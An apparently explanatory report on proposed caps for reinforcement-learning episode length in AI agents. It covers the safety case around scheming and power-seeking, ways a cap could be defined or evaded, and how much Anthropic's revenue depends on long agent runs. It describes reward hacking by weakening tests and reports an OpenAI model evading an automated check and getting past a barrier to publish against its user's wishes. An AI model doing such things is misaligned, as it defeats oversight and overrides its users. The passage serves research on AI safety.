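# Commercial demand for long-running AI agents and the durability of limits on training episode length

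## What a training-horizon cap is and what it is meant to prevent

A training-horizon cap is a proposed safety limit on reinforcement learning. It restricts how long a task may run during training, or how late a consequence may still count towards the model's score. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or a person grades the attempt, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Language models start out as predictors of text. Developers use reinforcement learning to turn them into agents, systems that use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out work over many steps.

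People who favour a cap worry that very long training tasks teach models to pursue distant goals more persistently than anyone asked them to. Developers still have a commercial reason to train on such tasks, because customers pay for agents that can work for hours without supervision. Whether a cap could last despite that demand depends partly on what it would limit and how strong the safety argument for it is.

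### How an agent learns from a score

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the starting prompt to scoring. The trajectory is the record of the model's outputs, its tool calls and what the tools returned during the episode. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a bug might read some files, edit a few, run the program, edit again, and declare the job finished after forty minutes. A script then runs the project's tests and gives a score of 1 if they all pass and 0 if they don't. This is an outcome reward, a score that depends only on the final result.

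A common recipe has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each score with the average. Suppose three attempts out of eight pass. The average is 0.375, so a passing attempt stands 0.625 above it and a failing attempt 0.375 below. For each attempt, the training program nudges the model's parameters θ in the direction

(R − b) · Σₜ ∇θ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

where R is the attempt's score, b is the average, aₜ is the model's output at step t, hₜ is everything the model had in view at that point, and π is the probability the model gave to that output. Put in words, every output in a passing attempt becomes a little more likely and every output in a failing attempt a little less. The formula makes no distinction between the insight that found the bug, a detour that did nothing, and an edit that quietly weakened one of the tests. Over thousands of attempts the detours mostly wash out,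 because they turn up in failures about as often as in successes. The weakened test doesn't wash out, since it really does raise the score. Researchers call this reward hacking.

A consequence of the agent's work affects its training only if it happens before R is computed and R depends on it. If the bug fix makes the program crash two weeks later, the crash cannot alter the update, because the script has already computed R. A developer could include such crashes in R by waiting two weeks and counting crash reports before computing it. The agent would still work for only forty minutes, but its training would reward it for what happens over two weeks.

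### What the cap would limit

This is why the definition of a cap covers both the length of the episode and the delay of the reward. A one-hour cap on episode length would rule out training on a task that takes the agent a day. It would allow the forty-minute bug fix with the two-week wait, unless the cap also covered late consequences. (Hours are only one possible unit; steps and tokens are others, and each leaves its own loopholes.)

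A run-time limit, by contrast, restricts how long a finished model may work without human involvement. Suppose a company wants an agent to move its payment system to a new programming framework, which might take fifteen hours. Under a one-hour training-horizon cap, the developer could train the agent only on tasks that end and are scored within an hour, but the company could still leave the finished agent running all night. A one-hour run-time limit would allow training episodes that last days, but the finished agent would have to stop every hour until an engineer let it continue. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating agents according to the sequences of actions they take autonomously, which is closer to a run-time limit than to a training-horizon cap.

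A training-horizon cap is easily confused with the "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reports for each model it tests. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. An agent might finish in forty minutes a task that takes an engineer eight hours, and an episode built on that task would fit under a one-hour cap. So a cap on training length does not directly set a ceiling on METR's measure.

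### The argument for short episodes

An outcome reward doesn't specify how the model should reach the outcome. This matters fairly little in a five-minute episode, because the model can take only a limited number of actions, a person could read all of them, and a model that runs into an obstacle mostly runs out of time. In a day-long episode, the model can run into the same obstacle, fail to get around it forty times, and still collect the full reward if the forty-first attempt works. Training then strengthens the habit of trying again and whatever workaround succeeded, neither of which the developer asked for.

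Episode length also changes which early actions are useful. In a day-long episode, a model can benefit from spending the first hour gathering access rights, computing resources or information that it doesn't need immediately. Safety researchers call such steps instrumental, and some of them (acquiring resources, avoiding shutdown) would help with almost any goal. They fear that a sufficiently capable model with a long-term goal would find it useful to gain power over the people who might correct it.

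*A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* includes an "adequate temporal horizon" among the conditions for an AI to seek power through a takeover. The AI's goal must allow enough time for the takeover to succeed and for the resulting power to then serve the goal. An agent that cares only about fetching a coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that would take longer than that.

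Supporters therefore hope that a cap would give models less practice at persisting through obstacles and reduce the direct pressure training puts on them to care about the far future. Either benefit could occur without the other, and the arguments about far-future goals are much harder to settle.

### Why short episodes do not guarantee short-term goals

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is whatever natural-seeming stretch of time developers choose to call an episode, usually because they give the reward at the end of it, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The *incentivized episode* is the stretch of time over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimise. If training runs from January 1 to July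 1, the incentivized episode may be much shorter than six months but cannot be longer, because no consequence more than six months away can have influenced any update to the model.

A developer could cap the intuitive episode and still be wrong about the incentivized one. Carlsmith's example is an agent that chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent, with each day counted as an episode. If training creates no pressure to consider later days, the agent should learn to take the point. Krueger and colleagues tested simple agents on a similar problem in 2020, and by Carlsmith's account plain policy-gradient training (the sort of update in the bug-fixing example) learned to take it. Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of how well each action has paid so far, sometimes learned to give the points away about 90% of the time, even though the algorithm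 ignored reward from future days. Carlsmith's tentative explanation is that an agent which often gives also often receives points from the day before, and the algorithm wrongly credits those points to that day's choice to give.

Selection between models can create the same kind of leak. Carlsmith imagines a developer who has 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each and keeps the agent that does best in the final game. An agent that could sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last one would have an advantage, even if each game counted as its own episode. He thinks this kind of selection may influence models much more weakly than ordinary training updates do. He also says he finds the details of reinforcement learning hazy, and recommends examining the particular training process closely and running experiments. That seems right, because a developer can't determine the incentivized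 episode from a configuration file.

Even if the developer gets all of this right, and no consequence beyond ten minutes affects an update, the model may still learn a longer-term goal. Suppose it is rewarded for the gold coins it collects within those ten minutes. A model whose goal is to collect coins in the next ten minutes will score well, but so may one whose goal is to collect as many as possible over all time. Carlsmith gives several reasons why training might produce the long-term goal. It might be simpler, and training may favour simple goals. Its simplicity might even free some capacity for collecting coins, so that the model earns slightly more reward. Or the long-term goal might earn somewhat less and survive anyway, because training does not select perfectly for reward. As a loose analogy, he notes that some people care about consequences a trillion years away, although natural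 selection has never acted on them.

None of this shows how often it would happen, and the analogy with evolution is weak evidence on that question. The objection to the cap is still serious, because a cap removes a source of pressure towards long-term goals without adding any pressure against them.

Developers may also want a model to have long-term aims and use short episodes to instil them. A supervisor could reward a model within minutes for decisions that look likely to raise a company's profit next year. Carlsmith doesn't count that year as part of the incentivized episode, because the score depends on the supervisor's forecast and not on the actual profit. MONA, a training method that pairs short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval, relies on the same separation between forecast and outcome. Ordinary safety training is somewhat similar. Carlsmith observes that a laboratory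 that trains a chatbot on short conversations still wants it to refuse to help with a bomb that won't go off for a decade.

A training-horizon cap is meant to keep a model's own final goals too short-term to make seizing power worthwhile, not to remove all regard for the long term. Such a model could still do long-range work. Carlsmith imagines one that suggests, step by step, how to make a billion dollars legally within a year, while caring only about the immediate reward for each suggestion. If its user can recognise good steps without being able to invent them, the user gets the long-term result. He grants that the user may fail to recognise bad steps, that others could easily turn such a model into a long-term optimiser, and that developers may train for long-term goals anyway because it works better. On balance, he thinks training towards long-term goals makes scheming more likely, whether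 the episodes are long or are short ones designed for the purpose.

### An early dispute about short-horizon training

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* that reinforcement learning gets rapidly harder as tasks get longer. If the reward arrives only after H steps, and each step has a probability p of leading into a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward is (1 − p)^H. With p at 1%, that chance is about 37% for 100 steps but roughly 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps, which leaves very little to learn from. They concluded that powerful systems with short-term training objectives would exist, and that safety work should perhaps focus more on systems restricted to short time horizons. They acknowledged that short episodes might accidentally produce long-term goals, but considered this an easier problem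 than aligning a system built to care about the long term.

A critic in the comments thought that developers would lengthen the horizon themselves when they retrained models to fix problems. Someone who wants good code from a model can judge the code and the reasoning by reading them, or can run the code and see what users report in the first hour. Running it is a better test, but it also gives the model something to gain from manipulating the measurements. If the developer notices manipulation later, they may be tempted to give that behaviour a bad score and train again. The critic thought this would directly introduce longer-term goals, because the training would then include a consequence that surfaced after the original scoring window. This makes a cap harder to keep, since a careful developer will want to correct problems that only show up late.

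Edelman replied that a company using a misaligned model would have reason to act because it would bear much of the damage itself, as it would with a dishonest employee or shoddy accounts. The critic expected strong pressure in the other direction, with a lot of "if we don't do this someone else will". Edelman also doubted that short-term training would reliably produce hidden long-term goals. A model with a suitable short-term objective can learn across many episodes how to score well, while one with a distant goal has to work out, by default within each episode, that scoring well serves that goal. He expected this to give worse results. He added that deceptive misalignment would have to happen "extremely consistently" for the opposing view to be right.

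That last point counts against the claim that loss of control is the normal outcome of building powerful AI, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular model is safe because its episodes were short. Edelman and Carlsmith would also define "short" differently. When a commenter described an agent rewarded for *predicted* long-term consequences, Edelman called it an interesting middle ground but thought it closer to a long-term agent.

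In the discussion under Barak and Edelman's essay, one participant also proposed something like a common rule. The participant expected that a little end-to-end training, which rewards a system for completing the entire task, would mostly make human-like steps more competent. Prolonged end-to-end training could bring novel and scarier behaviour, though it would perhaps take a very large amount of compute. The participant suggested that the world would be significantly safer if laboratories agreed that it is unacceptable to penalise individual steps that people dislike while still selecting for overall success. Doing both is likely to teach the system to disguise its scheme. This rule is narrower than a training-horizon cap and somewhat different in kind, since a developer could break it with a ten-minute episode.

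### What developers expect and what they have seen

Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that developers would not run reinforcement learning over year-long trajectories, and would perhaps go to "a week or a month at most". He gave the interview before Anthropic released the third version of its safety policy in February 2026, and was speaking for himself, not for Google DeepMind.

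From this, Shah infers that a badly trained model would probably learn, by default, to cheat in whatever way gets a high score by the end of the week, or whatever the training horizon was. He thinks this is very different from the kind of ambitious goal that would make taking over the world useful. He says he has no argument that rules out deception learned on relatively short tasks generalising to long ones, but he doesn't think that should be the starting prediction.

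Shah's remark is a forecast of what developers will do, not a commitment. A week is also a long time for an agent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, describes an internal model that the company had trained for long-running tasks and that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed. It often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models tended to stop and return to the user. In one case it spent about an hour finding a way past a technical barrier so that it could publish a result somewhere its user had not wanted it published. In another it disguised part of what it was doing from an automated check that had already blocked it. OpenAI stresses that steps that each look acceptable can add up to something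 no one would have approved.

This is fairly good evidence for the worry about persistence, but weaker evidence that episode length is the cause. OpenAI doesn't say how long the training episodes were, and it did not compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained on short tasks. The earlier models presumably differed in general ability as well. The incidents also don't show that the model had goals beyond its work. It was trying to post a benchmark result and to solve a problem it had been given, which roughly fits Shah's default prediction. A weekly or monthly limit of the sort he has in mind would still have allowed an hour of determined effort in the wrong direction.

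OpenAI's own account of its remedy also complicates the simple safety case for a cap. The company says its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. If that result holds up, some long-horizon training makes agents safer at long jobs, and a strict cap might rule out a useful fix. OpenAI says it also paused access to the model, built new evaluations from the failures, and added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause a session. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. By its own assessment, they caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and what they missed was low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

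Cohen, Kolt and colleagues would not rely on testing and repair of this kind for the most capable systems. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), they argue that an advanced agent that aims to maximise its reward has a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop if those humans may at some point withhold the reward. They extend the argument from reinforcement learning to "long-term planning agents" in general, and they think tests are unlikely to uncover the danger once such agents are capable enough. Their central recommendation is that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They also propose mandatory reporting and controls on production, including stringent controls on the resources needed to build such agents.

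Their ban and a training-horizon cap cover some of the same systems, but not all. A model trained on one-hour episodes would comply with a one-hour cap, but could still fall under their ban if it could plan over years far better than people can. A clumsy agent trained on week-long tasks would break the cap but probably not concern them. One advantage of the cap is that it limits something a developer directly controls, while the ban depends on what the finished system can do.

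No developer is known to have adopted a training-horizon cap. OpenAI does not mention one in its account of its long-running model, and says it will keep testing models over longer trajectories.

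## How the limit could be defined, and what each definition leaves open

A developer adopting a training-horizon cap would first have to decide what to count. The choice matters because the same job can be short in one unit and very long in another.

Suppose an agent in training has to add a new payment method to an online shop's software. A skilled engineer would need 8 hours. The agent finishes in 50 minutes, makes 400 tool calls and fills 6 context windows. A context window is the most text a model can process at once, measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. If each window holds 100,000 tokens, the trajectory is about 600,000 tokens long. When the agent stops, a script runs the shop's tests and computes the score. The table compares this job with six possible caps, using round numbers for illustration.

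| Unit | Illustrative cap | The job | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the trajectory | 1,000,000 | about 600,000 | Passes |
| Tool calls | 200 | 400 | Breaks |
| Context windows | 1 | 6 | Breaks |
| Wall-clock time | 1 hour | 50 minutes | Passes |
| Human-equivalent task time | 1 hour | 8 hours | Breaks |
| Delay between an action and the last consequence that affects its reward | 1 hour | 50 minutes at most | Passes |

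### Tokens, tool calls and context windows

A token cap limits how much text the model handles before scoring. Developers already have something similar. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which an episode is one generated response that ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length. The training program can count tokens exactly, but the rule has to specify which tokens count. The agent in the example might have written only 120,000 of its 600,000 tokens and read the rest. If the rule counts the full context again at every tool call, 400 calls with an average context of 50,000 tokens add up to 20 million.

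A fixed token cap allows the same amount of work however fast the chips are, but it allows longer jobs as models need fewer tokens for the same work. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) reports that this coding model used 30% fewer thinking tokens than its predecessor at the same effort setting, while doing better on a standard set of software bugs. A token cap also does little to limit waiting, since an agent could wait two days for a result and barely add to its token count. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reproduce machine-learning papers, and found that its turns came quickly while it was reading and coding, then slowed as it waited for experiments to run.

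Counting tool calls addresses the worry about persistence more directly, since the agent acts on something outside itself with each call. Tool calls are also easy to log. But one call can start a script containing a hundred commands, and training under a tight cap would encourage a model to write such scripts.

Agents that work in parallel split this unit in two. Suppose the agent makes 40 calls itself and hands the remaining 360 to four subagents, copies that each make 90 calls at the same time. The total is still 400. But the longest unbroken chain of calls is only 130, which would pass the cap of 200. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), on training groups of research agents, keeps both figures: a "sequential-equivalent cost" for all the work and a critical-path cost for the longest branch. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, the Chinese developer's announcement of an open-weight model, gives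 the second kind of count as

Critical steps = Σₜ (S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t))

where S_main(t) is the main agent's steps at stage t and the maximum picks out the slowest subagent at that stage. Moonshot used this measure during training to force the model to find parallel strategies. A cap on critical steps would probably have the same effect, so that developers would comply by training larger groups of agents. A cap on the total avoids that, and seems the better choice if the concern is how much the system can try before anyone scores it.

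The limit could be a number of context windows, which seem a natural unit because a model has to rely on notes or a summary once its window is full. Some developers fix this number in advance. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gave its two models windows of 64,000 and 80,000 tokens and allowed at most three summaries, and therefore four windows, per attempt. The payment job would not have fit. But the count depends at least as much on the size of the window as on the job. If the developer buys enough memory for a window of 600,000 tokens, the same 400 calls fit into one window and the job is within the limit. Subagents complicate the count further, because each has its own window.

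### Agent hours and human hours

A wall-clock cap limits the time from the starting prompt to scoring. Most people mean wall-clock time when they say "a one-hour task". Liu and colleagues used such a cap for purely practical reasons, because a full attempt at reproducing a paper could take more than 12 hours. They stopped attempts after 2 hours in the first stage of reinforcement learning, then after 4 and 6 hours in later stages, and graded whatever code existed by then. They also paused unfinished attempts and resumed them in the next round of training, to keep their machines busy. Anyone defining a cap would have to specify whether the clock runs during such pauses.

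Hardware also changes hours more than any other unit. Suppose the agent in the example spends 30 of its 50 minutes generating text and 20 waiting for tests. On chips that generate text three times as fast, the job takes 30 minutes. A developer with a half-hour cap could then train on it, though it still involves the same 400 calls. Parallel work also shortens the job. At the original pace, a critical path of 130 calls would take about 16 minutes. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Moonshot claims that up to 100 subagents making up to 1,500 tool calls can cut execution time by a factor of as much as 4.5. A fixed wall-clock cap would therefore allow more activity over the years even if no one amended it.

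A task that takes a person 8 hours has the same human-equivalent time whatever chips the developer buys and however many subagents it runs. To measure that time, someone has to pay skilled people to do the task and time them, or else guess. Timing people is feasible for a test suite like METR's, less so for the very large number of tasks in a training run, and impossible for a research problem that no one has solved. This definition also doesn't limit how long an agent persists at an easy task. If a person with the right password could do a job in twenty minutes, the job falls under a one-hour cap even if an agent spends ten hours and 5,000 calls trying to get past the login page.

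A limit on the delay between an action and the last consequence that affects its reward would restrict which consequences training can respond to, not how much work the agent does. In the example, the longest delay is 50 minutes, from the agent's first call to the test results, but it would be two weeks if the developer also counted customers' failed payments over the following fortnight. Faster chips and parallel agents shorten only the part of the delay that the agent spends working. To measure the delay, the developer needs to know when the last information used in the score was created. That is easy when the score comes from a script that runs tests, but much harder for several common ways of training.

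### How a short episode can teach long-run consequences

If training episodes stop after an hour, the model can still learn about the second hour, depending on what the training program does at the cut-off. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues describe two cases in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

In one, the program treats the limit as the real end. The agent learns to maximise the truncated return, the sum of rewards up to the last step T:

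G(t:T) = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γ^(T−t−1) R_T

The discount factor γ, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Rewards after T aren't in the sum. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot this way, with 300-step episodes and the remaining time as one of its inputs. It learned to hop forward efficiently and then throw itself forward at the end of the episode, which gained a little distance but would have made it fall if the simulation had continued. The cap had its intended effect, since the agent disregarded what would happen after the limit. But an agent trained this way also has no reason to leave things in good order when its time runs out.

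In the other case, the program treats the limit as an interruption and adds an estimate of what would have followed:

v(s) = E[ G(t:T) + γ^(T−t) v(S_T) | Sₜ = s ]

Here v(s) is the value of situation s, the total future reward the agent can expect from there, and S_T is the situation at the cut-off. Because v is unknown, the program learns an approximation from all the episodes together. Using one learned estimate to improve another is called bootstrapping.

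A small grid shows how this carries information across the limit. Reaching one corner earns a reward of 50 and reaching the opposite corner earns 20, each move subtracts 1, and every episode ends after three steps. An agent in a square next to the 50 corner learns that the square is worth 49. An agent one square further away may never reach the corner, but when it moves to the square next to the corner, the program uses that square's value to calculate the value of the one it left: −1 + 0.99 × 49, or about 47.5. The next square out is worth about 46.0, and so on across the grid. In the experiment, the agent learned to head for the 50 corner from anywhere, including squares more than three steps away. An agent that knew its remaining time and treated the limit as the end learned to stay where it was if neither corner was close enough.

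With the same change, the hopping robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. Pardo and colleagues add that the method needs reliable value estimates, which may require starting episodes from widely varied situations when the episodes are short. Both conditions are easier to meet with a simulated robot than with an agent that edits other people's software.

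Yang and colleagues find that nearly all current methods for training language models credit a response with its actual final score, with no discounting, and that bootstrapping remains largely unexplored. A cap on episode length would give developers a reason to explore it. They might not need a separate value estimate, because a grader that scores how likely half-finished software is to succeed does much the same job. Carlsmith similarly argues that if a human supervisor could predict consequences perfectly, the resulting updates could be identical to those from waiting to see what happens.

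### Chains of short episodes

Developers can also split a long job into shorter episodes. A day's work, for example, could become 24 one-hour episodes, each starting with the files and notes from the previous one. (Ordinary software can run a finished model the same way, but that is separate from training.) Whether the chain respects a one-hour cap depends on whether results in later episodes affect the scores of earlier ones.

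If each hour gets its own score, and that score affects only the outputs of that hour, the model gets no direct credit for writing notes that help it later. It can still get some credit indirectly, depending on which average the program compares each score with. If eight attempts all start from the same notes, better notes raise all eight scores and their average together, so the comparison cancels the notes' effect. If the program instead averages over attempts that start from different notes, the attempts that inherited good notes score above average, and the update strengthens whatever the model did in them. Since the same model wrote the notes, the update may also strengthen its habit of writing good ones. Carlsmith raises a similar possibility for the agent that chooses between its own reward and the next day's, and says he is unsure whether it holds.

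This subtlety doesn't arise if one final score applies to the whole chain. Some developers now train models this way to work across several context windows. They use a technique called compaction, in which the model summarises the session when the window is nearly full and continues in a fresh window that contains the summary. Many products use compaction with a finished model, but when a developer includes it in training, the model also learns to summarise well.

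*Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Federico Cassano and Sasha Rush of Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, describes the procedure for the company's Composer model. The model works until it reaches a fixed number of tokens, receives a request to summarise, thinks about what to keep, writes the summary, and carries on from there. At the end, the program applies the final reward to every token in the chain, including the summaries. Cassano and Rush say this provides a training signal from trajectories much longer than the context window. In one test, an early version worked for 170 turns on getting the video game *Doom* to run on an unusual simulated processor, and condensed more than 100,000 tokens into about 1,000, with notes on what was still broken and what to try next.

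OpenAI says that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was its first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction, and that it has seen the model work on a task for more than 24 hours. The 24-hour figure is for the finished model, and OpenAI does not say how long the training episodes were or how it distributed the reward.

*CompactionRL* has the mathematics. Li and colleagues divide an attempt into segments, some of work and some of summary, and give all of them the same final reward. They then noticed a problem. If the program processes each segment separately, it places the reward at the end of every segment, and early actions look much closer to success than they were. Their correction multiplies each token's credit within its segment by

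(γλ)^N

where λ is a setting slightly below 1 that makes credit fade with distance and N is the number of trained tokens that came after the segment. An action in the first window thus gets credit according to its approximate distance from the end of the whole job. Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, uses the method in training its GLM-5.2 model, which has 750 billion parameters.

When Li and colleagues kept the working model fixed and changed only the model that wrote the summaries, the success rate on software bugs ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. A shared reward therefore gives the model an incentive to write summaries that help it finish the job. A developer could record the payment job's six windows as six episodes of about eight minutes each, all within a ten-minute cap. A sensible rule would count everything that shares a reward as one episode, so the job would again count as 50 minutes.

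### Harms that come to light later

A developer may return to an episode after closing it and computing its score. Suppose the payment agent passed its tests by switching off a fraud check, and a customer notices three months later. The developer finds the old trajectory, marks it as bad and trains on it again. The delay between the action and its last consequence is now three months, as the critic of Barak and Edelman feared.

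The cap conflicts with ordinary maintenance when a developer discovers a fault late, such as learning after three months that an agent switched off a fraud check. Forbidding the correction leaves a known fault in place, but exempting corrections allows training on consequences at any distance. Almost any late result can count as a correction, so the exemption could nullify the cap. A compromise would let the developer write new short tasks in which an agent could switch off a fraud check, and have the grader look for that before the hour is up. The late discovery would then influence which tasks the developer writes, but no update would depend on what happened three months after an action.

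Strictly speaking, even this selects on long-run results, as does any decision to keep a training method because the models it produced turned out well. A cap probably has to allow selection this indirect, because banning it would forbid developers to learn from experience. The cap should be stricter about a developer that produces hundreds of versions of a model, runs each for a week and keeps the best.

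### Copying a model that had no cap

All the gaps so far involve rewards. Distillation doesn't need rewards, because it trains one model to imitate another by making each of the other model's outputs more likely. A cap that applies only to reinforcement learning therefore doesn't cover it.

The *KLong* experiment shows how much longer a student model can work after imitating another model's long trajectories. Before any training with timeouts, Liu and colleagues collected thousands of trajectories from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, as it reproduced research papers. The trajectories were too long for the student's context window, so the team cut them into overlapping pieces and put the task description and the paper at the start of each. After imitating the pieces, the student took 733 turns per task on average, up from 115, and ran for 8.9 hours, up from 1.5. The reinforcement learning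 that followed never let an attempt run longer than 6 hours. A developer that used the same recipe with only the 2-hour stage of reinforcement learning could report a 2-hour cap and still have an agent that works for many hours.

Liu and colleagues also discarded trajectories that a grader scored poorly. Such filtering resembles the update in the bug-fixing example with R set to 1 or 0 and no average subtracted, because early outputs in a long trajectory are kept for training only if the final result is good. A cap could therefore treat filtered examples as scored episodes and count their full length. It is less clear how a cap should treat unfiltered ones. *KLong* measures turns, hours and scores, so it does not show whether a student also learns longer-term goals from its teacher or only the habit of continuing to work.

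### The definition closest to the safety aim

If the aim is to keep training from pushing a model towards distant goals, Carlsmith's incentivized episode is the obvious starting point. Developers could turn it into a rule that no update may change the probability of an output based on anything that happened more than H hours after it. "Anything" would include the final score of a chain, a late penalty, and a filter on examples for imitation. H would be measured in calendar time because the concern is plans that need real-world time to succeed, and faster chips don't shorten that time.

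The rule seems to need two additions. Carlsmith leaves forecasts out of his definition, so it would allow the hopping robot's value estimates, even though they train the agent for the long run about as directly as anything could. The rule would have to forbid adding a learned estimate of rewards beyond H. It should presumably still allow a person to approve a step because it looks wise for the long term, which MONA depends on. The two are hard to separate, and a grader model that has learned from long-run results belongs with the forbidden estimates. A limit on calendar time also does little to limit persistence, since an agent can make a great many attempts in an hour. To limit persistence, the developer would need a separate cap on total tool calls, including those made by subagents.

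If H is one hour and the limit is 200 calls, the payment job meets the delay limit but exceeds the call limit. It exceeds both if the developer counts two weeks of failed payments.

H is harder to measure under this definition than tokens, calls or minutes, which a training program records anyway. To establish the delay, someone has to trace each score back to its sources: what the grader saw and when, what the grader itself learned from, which segments shared a reward, whether the program added a value at the cut-off, and where the examples for imitation came from. Carlsmith concedes that his concept is harder to measure and define than the everyday one. One way to test a boundary is to give the model a choice like the one between a point today and ten points for tomorrow's agent, with the larger reward falling after the limit. The developer could then run the training method and see whether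 the model learns to give up the earlier reward for the later one. If it does, reward after the limit is still shaping what the model learns. If it doesn't, the result is evidence only about that method in that environment, and the developer would have to repeat the test whenever either changed.

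## How much revenue depends on long autonomous runs

A training-horizon cap reduces a developer's revenue only where customers pay for jobs that a model trained under the cap would do noticeably worse. No developer is known to publish how much revenue comes from such jobs. Anthropic's accounts show how much the company earns and roughly how customers pay, and usage data gives some idea of how long agents work before they stop. Any estimate based on this information depends heavily on assumptions.

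### What Anthropic earns, and how

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 to sell shares to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.163 billion a year earlier. In 2023, its first year of commercial sales, Anthropic earned $41 million. A week after filing, it added third-quarter revenue, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts at $16.956 billion. Quarterly growth slowed to 47%, from 144% in the second quarter.

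Most of this money comes from metered use, where customers pay for the tokens that a model reads and writes. Anthropic expects such revenue to remain "the substantial majority of total revenue for the foreseeable future", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives $13.064 billion from metered use in the first half and $3.222 billion from subscriptions, or about 80% and 20%.

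Developers that charge by the token have a direct interest in long jobs, because an agent that works all night keeps adding to the customer's bill. Under a fixed monthly subscription, the same run adds to the developer's costs and brings in no extra revenue. But even with per-token pricing, revenue depends on the total number of tokens used, not on how long each run lasts. If adding a payment method to a shop's software uses 20 million tokens in one run, a hundred small bug fixes at 200,000 tokens each bring in the same amount, and a cap on training episode length would put only the revenue from the long run at risk.

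The growth figures are ambiguous in the same way. Net revenue retention compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier, and Anthropic puts it at about 900%. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that a group that spent $100 then would spend roughly $900 now, even after counting the customers who cut back or left. The calculation excludes individual subscribers. Longer runs could account for a ninefold increase, but so could three times as many employees each giving Claude three times as many ten-minute jobs.

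A few large customers could also change how much revenue depends on long runs. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $8.3 billion, though none exceeded 10%. About 250 customers had each spent at least $10 million over the previous twelve months. If one of the largest relied on agents that work for many hours, it alone could add several percentage points to the share of revenue at risk.

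Anthropic has since gone public at $83 a share, above the range it had proposed. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that this valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The company sold 956 million shares and its founders another 23 million, according to *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (WKNO, 2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, compared with SpaceX's $75 billion in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Private placements of another $26 billion bring the total above $107 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, and *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) puts the company's value that day at around $2 trillion. Even at the offer price, investors paid about 22 times the third quarter's annualized revenue, so they were mostly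 buying revenue that Anthropic doesn't have yet.

### Agent revenue is not the same as long-run revenue

Anthropic tells investors that its business is moving towards agents. In its prospectus, it calls them "Virtual Collaborators" and distinguishes them from chatbots and single-application assistants by their ability to work towards a goal for a long time. It released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a preview in February 2025, and followed it in January 2026 with Claude Cowork, which reads files and operates office applications. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that customers adopted Cowork faster than Claude Code at the same stage. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) attributes much of the company's growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work.

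None of this shows what share of revenue comes from agents. Anthropic divides its revenue into metered use and subscriptions, but that doesn't separate agents from other uses, since a retailer's customer-service bot and an overnight coding agent can both run on metered tokens. Product names are also becoming less useful for telling them apart. In September 2026, Anthropic began merging Cowork with its ordinary chat application, so that a user can move from a quick question to a job with many steps in the same conversation.

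When Anthropic announced a funding round in February 2026, it put Claude Code's annualized revenue at more than $2.5 billion, or about 18% of the company's $14 billion total. That share is a rough starting point. It excludes agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, so the share for all agents was presumably higher. Quarterly revenue has also more than tripled since the first quarter, and its mix may have changed a lot.

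Spending per user suggests that coding agents matter a great deal to revenue. In the third quarter, people on the Claude Enterprise plan who didn't use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. According to 华尔街见闻, the top 5% of those who did use it spent about 20 times as much, or around $1,500 a month. Among 100 Claude Code users, the top five would then spend about $7,500 a month. That would be just over half of the total if the other 95 spent $75 each, and about a fifth if they spent $300 each.

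How the heavy users spend their $1,500 a month is much less clear. One engineer might leave an agent running every night, while another might spend the same amount running a dozen short jobs at once all day and reading every result. Both count as heavy agent users, but a one-hour cap would threaten only the first engineer's spending.

### How long agents work in practice

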